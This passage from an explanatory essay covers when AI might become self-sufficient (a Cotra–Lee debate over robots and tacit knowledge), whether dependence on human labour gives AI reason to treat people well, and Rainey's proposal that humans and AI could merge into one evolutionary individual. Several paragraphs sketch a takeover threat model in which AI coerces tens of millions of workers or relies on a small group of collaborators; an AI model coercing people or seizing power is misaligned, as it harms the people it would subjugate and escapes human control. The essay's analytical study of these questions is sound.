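Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, has proposed a milestone for when AIs would no longer depend on humans. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build data centres. In January 2026, she thought AIs might become self-sufficient within five years and were more likely than not to do so within ten.

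The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee expects self-sufficient AI to take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 discussion with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, he gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years. He also sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

They disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, so progress in AI could quickly make them useful. Lee thinks the robots' hands are still far worse than human hands, and that the robots break down too often and cost too much to repair. He gives the example of Starship's delivery robots, which he had seen working well six years before the discussion. He expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't.

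Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this kind of work, and that more intelligent systems could learn the rest by trial and error. She adds that superintelligent AI might not need humanoid robots if it could design tiny machines that copy themselves, as bacteria do.

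Both put the number of people currently needed to sustain AI in the tens of millions. Lee expects AI will be able to run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots can replace them, but he thinks this would still take tens of millions of people. Mines, forests and cables are spread around the world, and each needs somebody nearby for the tasks that machines can't do.

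If Lee is right, AI will depend on people for a long time, but in Lo and Zhao's model that won't necessarily lead it to treat them well. A miner whose quartz goes into chips for every AI company supports all lineages alike, so no lineage gains an advantage by treating the miner well. For good treatment to bring an advantage, people would have to withhold their labour from AI that harmed them and give it to AI that helped. In the example with a 20% threshold, the incentive from restoration would also disappear once AI could do a fifth of the restoring, long before it could do all of it.

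Dependence on human labour gives AI a strong reason not to kill everyone. As Planned Obsolescence points out, AI that did so before becoming self-sufficient would destroy itself too. But if AI needed 50 million workers, that would be only about 0.6% of the people alive today, and AI could force them to work. Cotra therefore wants researchers to track how many people AI needs. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing collaborators could support an AI takeover.

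### Could humans and AI become one individual?

Lo and Zhao treat humans and AI as two populations that can always separate. Paul Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg have proposed that the two might instead merge into one evolutionary individual. They mainly compare this to the merger of microbes that produced the complex cell. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they imagine humans providing reproduction and energy while AI handles information.

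A merger would solve the problem of shared benefits. If an AI could reproduce only together with its own human partner, helping that person would benefit its own copies and not those of other AIs. No one would have to judge which AI systems deserved help.

Rainey argues in his 2026 paper that for a human and an AI to become a new individual, they would have to reproduce as a unit, and their offspring would have to inherit features of the partnership. Such pairs would also have to differ in how well they reproduced. Dependence and cooperation alone would not be enough. If AI lineages could still copy themselves separately, the partners' interests might diverge, and some form of policing or choice of partners would have to keep the partnership together.

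An experiment with bacteria in Rainey's 2023 paper shows how selection on pairs can work. His colleagues filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which differed only in their fluorescent protein. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the communities and used each to start two new ones. When they chose at random, the green bacteria, which grew slightly faster, had taken over every community after 35 rounds. Both colours survived when they chose the communities closest to an even mixture.

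The red bacteria survived because the experimenters kept removing communities that had lost the balance, not because the green ones benefited from them. Rainey predicts that interactions between the partners would eventually evolve and make this outside selection unnecessary. He cites mathematical models in which this happens, but the experiment didn't show it. For humans and AI, he suggests that a law could provide the heredity at first, by requiring parents to pass the contents of their AI devices on to their children. Natural selection would then act on human-AI pairs.

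Current AI is far from meeting these conditions. Rainey notes that people and their gut microbes would evolve as units only if babies got the microbes strictly from their mothers and picked up no others later. AI spreads in almost the opposite way, since a company can give millions of unrelated users the same new model on the same day. An AI that served a family badly could still spread this way if it served the company well.

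Rainey also describes a route through businesses. A company could record its routines and decisions in an AI system, then copy the system into new branches that recruit their own staff. Competition would favour the combinations of business and AI that produced the most successful branches. He expects such companies to select and keep people who comply with the AI's routines, so the AI would need human workers but have little reason to consider what they wanted.

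Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a human and an AI could become a unit of selection through shared reproduction without becoming a single mind. Shi distinguishes five levels of integration, from using AI as a tool to sharing memories that both partners can revise and use across many activities. People already commonly use AI to organise information, but nobody has established that the highest level exists. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) explains that Rainey is setting out how biologists could recognise a merger, not predicting one.

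Even a successful merger might not be good for people. When two microbes merged to form the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg is less worried, saying that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since the partners in many earlier mergers lost some autonomy but formed more complex and stable forms of life. That is a reason to expect the combined individual to last, but it is little evidence of how well its human part would live.
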